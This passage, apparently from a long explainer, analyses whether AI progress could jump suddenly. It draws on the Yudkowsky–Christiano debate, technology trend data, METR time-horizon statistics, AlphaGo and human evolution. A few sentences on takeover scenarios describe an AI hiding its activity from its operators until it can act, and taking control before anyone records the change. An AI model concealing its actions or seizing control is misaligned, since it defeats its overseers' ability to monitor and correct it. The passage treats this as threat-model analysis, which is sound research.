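| Anything else | Books produced | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

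This is roughly what Christiano would predict. Engineers work hardest on the features customers want, so they should find most of the improvements to those features early and leave fewer large ones for later. Less important features can be neglected until somebody like the designer of the *Great Eastern* takes an interest. Six trends are a very small sample, though, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question for further research.

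The survey also shows that a breakthrough and a jump in performance can come at different times. In 1986, researchers discovered a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at around 30 kelvin. The new idea astonished physicists and won a Nobel Prize, but the temperature wasn't radically above the earlier trend. Most of the measured gain came a year later, in the 140-year jump, when another material from the same family worked at over 90 kelvin.

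AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the present era of AI, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend in image labelling. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The survey included only these two AI trends, which are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards.

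### Is the base rate 5%, or much higher?

People in the wider debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano often mentioned a base rate of about 5% for big jumps in technology. A LessWrong reader objected that the true figure was much higher, citing the post *a prior for technological discontinuities*. The post goes through 50 technologies, from candles to spaceflight, and finds a plausible big jump in 12 of them, or 24%. If a more thorough investigation confirmed a third of these as large and robust, the rate would fall to 4 in 50, or 8%.

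The list depends on one person's judgment, and some of the entries are doubtful. Petroleum is included because its use took off after about 1850, but the use of something can grow quickly without any jump in what it can do. The transistor is listed as a "maybe", and the amount of computing a dollar could buy was rising at practically the same rate before and after the most important kind of transistor appeared in 1959.

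The percentage also covers a technology's whole history. People who worry about a sudden takeover need to know the chance of a jump shortly before AI becomes able to take control. AI could easily have a big jump too early to matter, or have had one already.

In AI Impacts' data, large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per year in each trend, which implies a chance of about 2% over twenty years. But they also accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. That figure is more relevant to how likely a particular stretch of progress is to arrive in a jump, and it is nearly three times the 5% that the LessWrong reader disputed. The researchers tended to choose trends that looked likely to jump, which should lower all of these estimates.

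AI Impacts described the base rate of large jumps as "extremely low" in its page on AGI, when it had verified only about five of them. Grace later wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts calls it an open question whether AI is a typical technology.

### Thousands of small insights

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for making better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked why a small group of AIs should succeed at this if nobody would believe that a company could.

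Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools.

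Hanson did not think this was true of everything. He listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the others, including what he called "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks have the opposite effect, because competitors can copy whatever works. He thought such leaks were the main reason farming and industry had spread more evenly than some earlier innovations.

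Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's conditions and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought recursivity and the advantage that past success gives in future competition together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. An AI that improves AI might directly improve the inventor, whereas a better computer mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason AIs would gain more from past success than human teams with good tools.

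Engelbart's failure shows that a few brilliant ideas may not be enough to take over anything. It is weaker evidence about what happens once most of the small insights already exist. The Chicago reactor took many people years of work, but the final step was only to withdraw a rod. Even if Hanson is right that nearly all innovation consists of small gains, one of the last gains could still have a large effect.

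In 2021, Yudkowsky gave the more recent example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked specialists with its accuracy. He suggested that many of its parts probably had precedents scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. If so, the jump came from one team combining many modest ideas. Christiano replied that he didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. He also thought that big surprises become less likely once large companies are competing for the same prize. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

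### What makes a technology jump?

Jumps seem most likely when an incomplete version can't do the job at all, as with flight and the critical mass of a bomb. Present AI does plenty of useful work even though it can't do everything a person can, which suggests that usefulness in general has no such threshold. But particular abilities might have one. Yudkowsky gives the example of concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide everything might act.

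AI Impacts disputes the argument that AGI will be impressive from the moment it first works because it will be such a new kind of thing. It says new inventions often start high on some measure, but rarely on one that people care about. The first aeroplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide. If AGI suddenly had a quality that could transform the economy, there should also be a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a good reason to watch broad measures, but it would be less reassuring if the sudden improvement took place inside a company and the AI took control before economists could record it.

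A technology can also improve suddenly because few people were working on it, or because somebody starts spending far more on it. AI companies compete fiercely to improve language models, so they seem unlikely to overlook an easy change that would make their models much better. They have had much less reason to explore a completely different approach thoroughly. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against a small missing part in today's models than against the kind of missing idea that Byrnes expects.

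The remaining condition is that people discover the key idea only once they have the resources to exploit it. Physicists learned how to release nuclear energy when governments could already afford an enormous project to use it. If AI still lacks a simple and powerful method of learning, whoever finds it will have data centres ready to run it, and the first serious version could be far more capable than any earlier system. AI Impacts considers a version of this argument and finds it weak, because few of the many simple things people have invented caused jumps. It would change its view given strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions do tend to cause jumps. The history of engineering can help answer only the second question.

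## How can removing one flaw be a major step?

Suppose an AI has to work through a task of many steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If it makes such a mistake on 1% of steps, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% at about 69 steps. If it makes one on only 0.1% of steps, its chance falls to 50% at about 693 steps. Raising its accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets it do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

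This shows how a minor repair might have an enormous effect, and why sceptics object to calling the problem "one flaw".

### The arithmetic

The effect of a repair depends on what share of mistakes it prevents. If one flaw causes a share *s* of all mistakes, removing it cuts the AI's mistake rate to 1 − *s* times the old rate, and the longest feasible task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Removing a flaw that causes 10% of mistakes makes feasible tasks about 1.1 times as long. Removing one that causes 60% makes them 2.5 times as long, and removing one that causes 90% makes them 10 times as long. These factors are the same whether the user wants a 50% or a 99% chance of success.

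The same repair looks more dramatic on longer tasks. On a ten-step task, cutting mistakes from 1% to 0.1% of steps raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. On a 693-step task, the same cut raises it from about one in a thousand to one in two. For someone who only needed the long task done, the repair would turn a useless AI into a useful one.

A repair's effect also depends on which flaws have already been fixed. Suppose an AI misreads its instructions on 0.6% of steps, forgets an earlier result on 0.3% and miscalculates on 0.1%. If its developers fix the forgetting first, feasible tasks grow from 69 steps to 99. If they fix the misreading first, tasks grow to 173 steps, and fixing the forgetting then takes them to 693, where miscalculation sets the limit. The same memory repair multiplies task length by 1.4 in the first case and by 4 in the second. As with the last rod in the Chicago reactor,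 the larger effect of the late repair depends on the work done before it.

"Only one flaw" presumably means that one flaw causes most of the failures people have noticed so far. Rarer flaws may be hard to notice until the AI attempts longer tasks. Hardly anyone believes that a real system has literally no other source of mistakes. If it did not, *s* would be 1, the formula would divide by zero, and the AI could finish a task of any length once somebody removed the flaw.

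One flaw could cause most of an AI's failures if it affects how the AI handles all its other mistakes. An AI that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them performs as if it made mistakes on 0.1%. Better checking would then help as much as preventing 90% of the mistakes, whatever their causes.

The economist Michael Kremer used similar mathematics in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which he named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of all the tasks needed to make it, multiplied together. If a product needs ten tasks, and one succeeds half the time while the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, raising the weak one to 99% lifts the chance that everything works from 46% to 90%. If the other nine each succeed only 80% of the time, the same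 repair lifts it from 7% to 13%. The chance roughly doubles in both cases, but only the first product becomes dependable.

Kremer's model helps explain why Dai's comparison between von Neumann and a typical professor is hard to apply to AI, since a similar adjustment might achieve very little in a system with many other weaknesses.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this kind of reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would take. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.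 Ord thinks this is probably because long tasks contain many subtasks, failing any of them ruins the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under Ord's model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In METR's figures, those lengths were 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

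Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fits a constant failure rate much worse. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, and the model would have failed about 6% of 27-minute tasks rather than the 20% implied by METR's curve.

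Some of the mismatch could be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and a note by METR (2026) left open whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. A METR researcher later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably the same model, so the ratio on the newer tasks was about 0.13. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even if the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon did not change, the ratio would rise only to about 0.16.

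*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation of METR's curves. It treats a task as a chess opponent that is stronger the longer the task is, and the agent wins or loses against the task as a whole. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has a chance of *h*/(*h* + *t*) of completing a task of length *t*. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet but still not Opus 4.5. On this view an agent has no error rate per step, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the errors a flaw causes.

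### Failures that cluster in certain tasks

The low ratio makes more sense if an agent fails certain tasks nearly every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had the same independent chance of success, as Ord's model implies for tasks of equal length, all six results would agree on only 3% to 7% of tasks in this range, but GPT-5's results agreed on about two-thirds.

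Other models show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If success depended only on a task's length, and repeated runs were independent, a system's runs at a task would all have had the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

A made-up agent shows how this could produce Opus 4.5's figures. Suppose the agent lacks one skill and so fails 16% of tasks at every length, while on the rest its chance of success halves with every 6 hours 26 minutes of task length. Its 50% horizon would be 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon 27 minutes, matching METR's estimates. If the agent gained the missing skill, its 80% horizon would rise to about 2 hours 4 minutes, 4.6 times as long, but its 50% horizon would rise only to 6 hours 26 minutes, 1.3 times as long. A company that needed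 reliable work would consider the repair a breakthrough, even though METR's headline chart would show an ordinary improvement.

The real failures were probably messier, but some of them seemed to depend on the type of task. Opus 4.5 succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, most of which were about cybersecurity, but at about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. The suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a few topics could easily distort the curve. More training in cybersecurity might have lengthened the measured horizon considerably without improving the agent much at anything else.

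Tasks of the same length can also differ widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation and concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. METR researchers disputed this in the replies, arguing that the curves they fit already include easy and hard tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length and 5 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. The test of Ord's model is therefore less precise than a ratio of 0.09 suggests, although the clustering also appears in the repeated runs.

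### Why the multiplier is uncertain

When failures cluster, an agent can also seem to become more reliable as it works. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is lower, and rises if *k* is higher. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, so people who survived the start of a task seemed especially unlikely to fail later. The Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve.

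This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' failure rates systematically decline. He had expected the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to come from a more human-like *k*, but Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models. Ord was puzzled, and thought the data might be too noisy.

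A falling average doesn't show that any single task gets safer as the agent works on it. The made-up agent above fails 16% of tasks because it lacks a skill, and these account for most of its failures on very short tasks but only a small share on long ones. Its average failure rate therefore falls with length, although it fails at a constant rate on every task it has the skills for. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that tasks with constant but different failure rates could produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's figures meet that condition.

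Zhao tried to separate the two explanations with repeated runs. If each task has a constant failure rate, and hard tasks are equally common at every length, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. For a typical frontier model in METR's newer data, two successes at one hour were about as likely as one success at 1.4 hours. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, perhaps because errors compound. Tasks might also get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint that relies on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the result was no longer clear for any frontier model.

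How much one repair helps depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If a repair removes a share *s* of the failure rate at every point in every task, the feasible task length grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/*k*), where *k* describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on.

| Share of failures removed | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6, typical of models in Ord's account of Hamilton's results) | Rising rate (*k* = 1.9, Zhao's median for frontier models on the newer data) |
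|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 4.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 46 times | 3.3 times |

So even if everyone agreed that one flaw caused 90% of failures, some could reasonably expect that removing it would let AI complete tasks three times as long, and others 46 times as long. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

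### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much people can gain by combining existing methods. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and it is hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game. The strongest earlier programs explored promising moves and judged each position by playing out many quick simulated games from it. AlphaGo kept this search and added neural networks. One, trained on human experts' games, suggested moves. Another, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position.

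AlphaGo combined tree search, neural networks and learning from self-play, all of which were already familiar. It beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that experts had thought a win over a human professional was at least a decade away.

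DeepMind also tested versions of its program with a part removed. The version that judged positions with both the network and the quick simulations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. Adding one known method to a program that already had the other made it far stronger, which seems to support the idea of a small missing part. But the version without the simulations was already better than every other Go program. Christiano's rule that somebody builds a slightly worse version first therefore held inside DeepMind, even though the public saw a sudden jump.

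AlphaGo took considerable effort to build, even though its parts were familiar. The team had to train several networks and make them work together during a search, and the largest version ran on more than a thousand processors. DeepMind also had much more money and hardware than most earlier Go projects, so some of the jump in performance came from a large company's resources. The jump was confined to Go, where a small advantage in every position is enough to win nearly every game.

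### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a better test because they improved general-purpose AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, about 0.28 points a month. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, which scored 135.9. The best score had risen 5.9 points in three months, which would have taken 21 months at the earlier rate.

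o1-preview arrived about a year and a half ahead of the trend, by the method AI Impacts used for other technologies. That is a large change for anyone who works with AI but far less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. The comparison is rough because the earlier trend covers only 15 months. A broad average can also hide bigger jumps in particular abilities. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch's index has no outside unit such as human time, which lets Epoch combine so many benchmarks but also makes a point on the index harder to interpret.

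Some people who follow AI closely call reasoning models the largest public advance of their period and still describe the models' development as continuous. OpenAI reportedly had an early prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. Companies usually test a new method on a small scale first, and outsiders see only the released models. Someone inside OpenAI could have watched the method improve gradually while the public index barely rose.

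This explains why the public saw a sudden change, but it doesn't show that the method was minor. Over the full 18 months to September 2024, the index rose by 0.56 points a month, twice its rate over the first 15 months. So progress inside the company could have been smooth and still have become much faster because of one change in training. The network design stayed the same, but scaling up the old training alone might not have produced the same gain. The example of reasoning models therefore leaves open whether AI needs new ideas, though it shows that a large improvement doesn't require a new network design.

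### One model, two harnesses

Perhaps the most striking result came from the smallest change to a system. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context as it works.

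The model was identical both times, so it evidently had most of the ability it needed, and the software around it, called the harness, accounted for most of the missing points. Developers can change a harness much faster than they can train a new model. This is a more direct example than AlphaGo of a small change with a sudden effect. A test with one harness can also badly underestimate what a model can do with another. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the standard result as the fair comparison between companies, but someone assessing danger would care more about the higher result.

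The benchmark limits what the gap can show. A score of 99.9% is practically the maximum, so an AI that barely solves these games could score about the same as one that could solve much harder ones. The score also depends partly on how efficiently the AI plays, so it doesn't measure mistakes per step. Putting the two scores into the error-share formula would suggest that feasible tasks had become 373 times as long, but the test doesn't support that. The games are also short and self-contained, with fixed rules, so an AI can play them perfectly and still fail at a project that lasts months or one where people are trying to stop it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

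We also can't tell from the gap how much work went into OpenAI's features, or whether they would have helped a weaker model. A better harness may help this much only once a model can already reason well about unfamiliar games, as Kremer's model would suggest. "Only one flaw" could describe Astra with the standard harness, a Go program that can't judge positions, or a language model that can't retain what it learns from experience. Developers could fix the first flaw with software they already had, but fixing the second took a large team and a great deal of hardware. Someone who says that AI has only one flaw left still has to explain how hard it is to fix, how many failures it causes, and what would go wrong next.

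## What does the step from apes to humans show?

When Christiano asked for historical examples of a late discovery that changes everything, Yudkowsky listed humans and chimpanzees twice. Unlike reactors and aeroplanes, which are only analogies for AI, human evolution is a case in which intelligence itself improved until one species dominated the planet.

Humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago and, by the figure Yudkowsky uses, still share 95% of their DNA. Their brains have much the same anatomy, although a human brain is around four times the size. Natural selection had time to change only a limited number of genes. Yet humans build nuclear power plants, and chimpanzees don't build even crude ones. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a brain's design can make it far more capable at almost everything, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

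### The last gear

In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared this to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", though he cautioned that evolution can't literally have left out a gear. A clock stops without one of its gears because the clockmaker designed the other parts to work with it, but nobody designed the ape brain around a part that would arrive millions of years later. The ape brain already did what an ape needed, and each new change had to be useful, or at least fairly harmless, when it appeared.

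Yudkowsky therefore asked what the last changes were, and offered two guesses. Brains might have become able to model or control themselves, which he called reflection. Or motivation might have changed, so that more curious individuals put the brainpower they already had to different uses. AI developers decide what their systems work on and don't have to wait for curiosity to evolve, so if the second guess is right, he wouldn't expect a similar jump in AI, but he would expect AI to be more effective at early stages than human evolution suggests.

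The human genome has about three billion letters, so even a 5% difference from apes comes to about 150 million letters. Most of these differences probably have little or no effect, but the rest could include a great many separate improvements.

### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano replied in 2018 that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection wasn't favouring those that were good at it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo calls this the changing selection pressures argument. A sprinter who takes up the long jump may improve enormously in one season, because she already has most of what she needs from sprinting. If she had trained for the long jump from the start, she would have improved more gradually.

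Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not favour a skill for helping distant descendants build factories. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an ape that shared its knowledge gained very little, even if its group gained a lot. Once these skills began to benefit the individuals who had them, they could improve quickly. AI companies try to make every model useful, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

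He also argued that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose you give a 10% chance that intelligence improves in sudden jumps and think that, if it doesn't, there was still a one-in-three chance that evolution would produce an abrupt rise for Christiano's reasons. An abrupt rise is then at most three times as likely if intelligence improves in jumps as if it doesn't, so your 10% should rise to 25% at most. But if you give Christiano's explanation only a one-in-twenty chance, your 10% could rise to 69%. Yudkowsky objected that theories that explain away inconvenient evidence often deserve a low probability to begin with.

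Yudkowsky's main answer, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, was that natural selection didn't reward humans for building nuclear plants either. It rewarded them for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Brains that could do this were also general enough for nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, without another change in the brain on that scale. He thinks this is evidence about how intelligence works, whatever evolution was selecting for.

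He conceded part of Christiano's point, writing that if developers aim for generality, its growth should look at least somewhat different from the human case. He also found it very plausible that AI will first become general while still weaker than a human. But he saw no reason why such an AI would then take years to become dangerous, since its developers could run it on a hundred times as much computing power.

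*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* supports Yudkowsky by arguing that natural selection can take only small steps each generation. If it still produced a rapid gain, some small changes to a brain must matter a great deal. The essay adds that AI developers, like natural selection, don't select for intelligence directly, since they train AI on narrower tasks that are easier to score. A commenter replied that selection for intelligence may have begun very late and then produced fast but continuous progress, in which case the human example is little evidence about AI either way. The commenter seems right that the gain didn't need a single steep step, because several million years is enough time for many ordinary ones.

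### Would culture have helped chimpanzees?

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking about culture, meaning the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills, but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. He asked whether simple changes would have made them much better at accumulating culture. In the comments, he defined "simple" changes as ones that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. If such changes were available all along, natural selection wasn't favouring them, as Christiano says. Ngo gave a 50% chance that they were available.

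Ngo considered three possible reasons why other animals never developed much culture. He thought the most likely, at 45%, was that natural selection didn't directly favour it. A speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and listeners risk being lied to. Ngo wasn't fully convinced, because many kinds of altruism evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. But he thought a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could plausibly give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

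He gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until a species has other abilities. He cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/(1 − *p*) learners for one to get it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture's value to a species therefore rises steeply, but without a sudden jump, as the species gets better at learning. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that makes mistakes on a long task.

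Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for an animal without strong general abilities. Human infants' skill at learning language, for example, may depend on abilities that evolved earlier. The last two explanations both favour Yudkowsky, because they imply that progress could speed up once the other abilities are in place, even if developers always aim for usefulness. Ngo's estimates are almost evenly split, with 55% for these two explanations together and 45% for Christiano's.

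Ngo was more sceptical that AI developers would keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement, and put the chance at 30%. For example, researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers might also reward the wrong thing by accident, because they train models on whatever they can measure. On the other hand, an AI can be valuable long before it is good at everything, because people can fill the gaps in its abilities, while a wild animal has to manage on its own.

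One commenter said that Christiano's reply seems to require a yes to both questions. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, which leaves 85% for Yudkowsky's view. Ngo, however, had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He said he was examining a rebuttal to a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that with each level he became less sure the argument was about the right thing. Another commenter thought the second question missed Christiano's point, and argued that even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, they would still be selecting for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should grow continuously.

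### Brains, language and knowledge

The lesson for AI also depends on which change set humans apart. If it was mostly brain size, humans support the view that ordinary improvements are enough, since a bigger brain is the nearest biological equivalent of more computing power. According to *Hard takeoff*, the human brain is three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew. Yudkowsky thinks better "software" mattered far more than size. He notes that four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, although this shows only that separate brains are a poor substitute for one large one.

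Language looks more like a last missing piece. Parrots can form words but have nothing close to a language, so language takes more than the physical ability to speak. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* reports that the biologist John Maynard Smith counted language-based human intelligence among eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside sexual reproduction and multicellular organisms. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* suggests that language, planned hand movements, music and dance may share one core mechanism. If so, a single change could have improved several abilities together, much as Yudkowsky imagines. However, the article first appeared in 1994 and presents the shared mechanism as a suspicion.

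The evidence from culture fits less easily with the idea that one decisive change separated humans from apes. Henrich, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that genes and culture have driven each other's evolution for over a million years. Useful knowledge gives good learners an advantage, and better learners accumulate more of it. *Beyond social learning*, a scientific review, also looks for the causes of cultural evolution in brains, behaviour and the make-up of whole populations. Human brains reached about their present size long before farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so most of humans' effect on the planet came after the last large change in brain size, as knowledge built up.

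Upbringing matters for the same reason. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky on feral children, who are raised without human company. He compares what they miss to a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass but account for much more than 2% of its performance. He doesn't think that sort of knowledge takes long to redevelop, compared with the brain's underlying design.

The genetic and fossil evidence is also consistent with human-like intelligence being fairly easy to evolve but rarely worth having. A large brain needs a lot of food, and most animals may do better without one. That would help Christiano explain why such intelligence took so long to appear, but it would also support Yudkowsky's claim that the necessary changes are small.

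Pope thinks humans rose so quickly for reasons specific to evolution. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass knowledge on, each generation could use far more learning than any individual could do alone. Pope puts this gain at around a billionfold and doubts that AI research could suddenly make a comparable one. Developers usually train new models from scratch, but each leading model already uses several times as much computing power as the one before. He argues that even perfect reuse of earlier training would therefore speed up progress much less than culture did.

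### Von Neumann and the typical professor

Wei Dai compares the mathematician John von Neumann with a typical professor, so his argument doesn't rely on the long evolutionary record. He concludes that a few tweaks might greatly improve an AI, but this depends on the claim that von Neumann's brain could not have contained independent improvements to many different parts.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes a related argument that she calls only "superficially plausible". The argument is that if the slowest and cleverest people have almost identical brains, the human range must be tiny compared with the range of possible minds, so AI should cross it almost instantly rather than spend years employable but limited. Language models, however, have now been in roughly that condition for several years.

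*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives a reason why differences between people may be weak evidence of how hard a brain is to improve. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if the human brain were extremely hard to improve. Similarly, a machine can be hard to design even though breaking a random part often makes it worse.

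Suppose the average person carries 1,000 slightly harmful mutations that affect thinking, scattered at random. The number would typically vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, and the luckiest person in a million would have about 850. That person's brain would have the same architecture as everyone else's but 150 fewer faults than average, so its advantage would come from many small independent improvements, contrary to Dai's assumption. Geneticists have found that differences in intelligence do depend partly on very many genetic variants with tiny effects. Dai could reply that many of these variants might act through one property, such as how reliably neurons signal, which an AI developer could perhaps improve with one adjustment. But his argument doesn't show that such a property exists.

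### What developers can take from the human case

In a few million years, natural selection turned apes into humans, who can learn skills their ancestors never needed. Developers therefore know that broad ability is possible, and Yudkowsky adds that this will remain true whatever else they build first.

But evolution took only one route. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2021 that training on huge datasets had opened another, in which AI learns shallower patterns across far more subjects. He thought GPT-3 was less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, though it could handle a much wider range of written problems. AI has become far more general since then, and people found uses for many of the models along the way. This fits Christiano's expectations better than a leap from chimpanzee to human, though it doesn't rule out a later leap. Ngo suggests that new ideas in AI now mainly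 help developers exploit computing power, so an idea that arrives when computing power is plentiful could produce a larger jump than it would have earlier.

Language models also learn from a written record that took people thousands of years to accumulate, which apes never had. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thought AI would probably be much better than people at passing on knowledge, but wasn't sure that this would matter as much as the difference between people, who do it all the time, and chimpanzees, who barely do it. If culture explains most of the human rise, AI has already received much of the benefit, and another jump of that size would need a different cause, such as AI that adds to human knowledge much faster than people can.

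## What do present AI systems lack, and would supplying it take a breakthrough?

Critics and developers of AI tend to name the same few gaps. Language models don't keep learning after their developers release them. They make too many mistakes on long tasks, they need far more examples than people do to learn something, and they show poor judgement in open-ended research, where somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking.

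METR's rising time horizons suggest that models are getting more reliable without any obvious change of approach. But the tasks they can complete dependably are still much shorter than the ones they complete only some of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, METR's estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time was less than a fifth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

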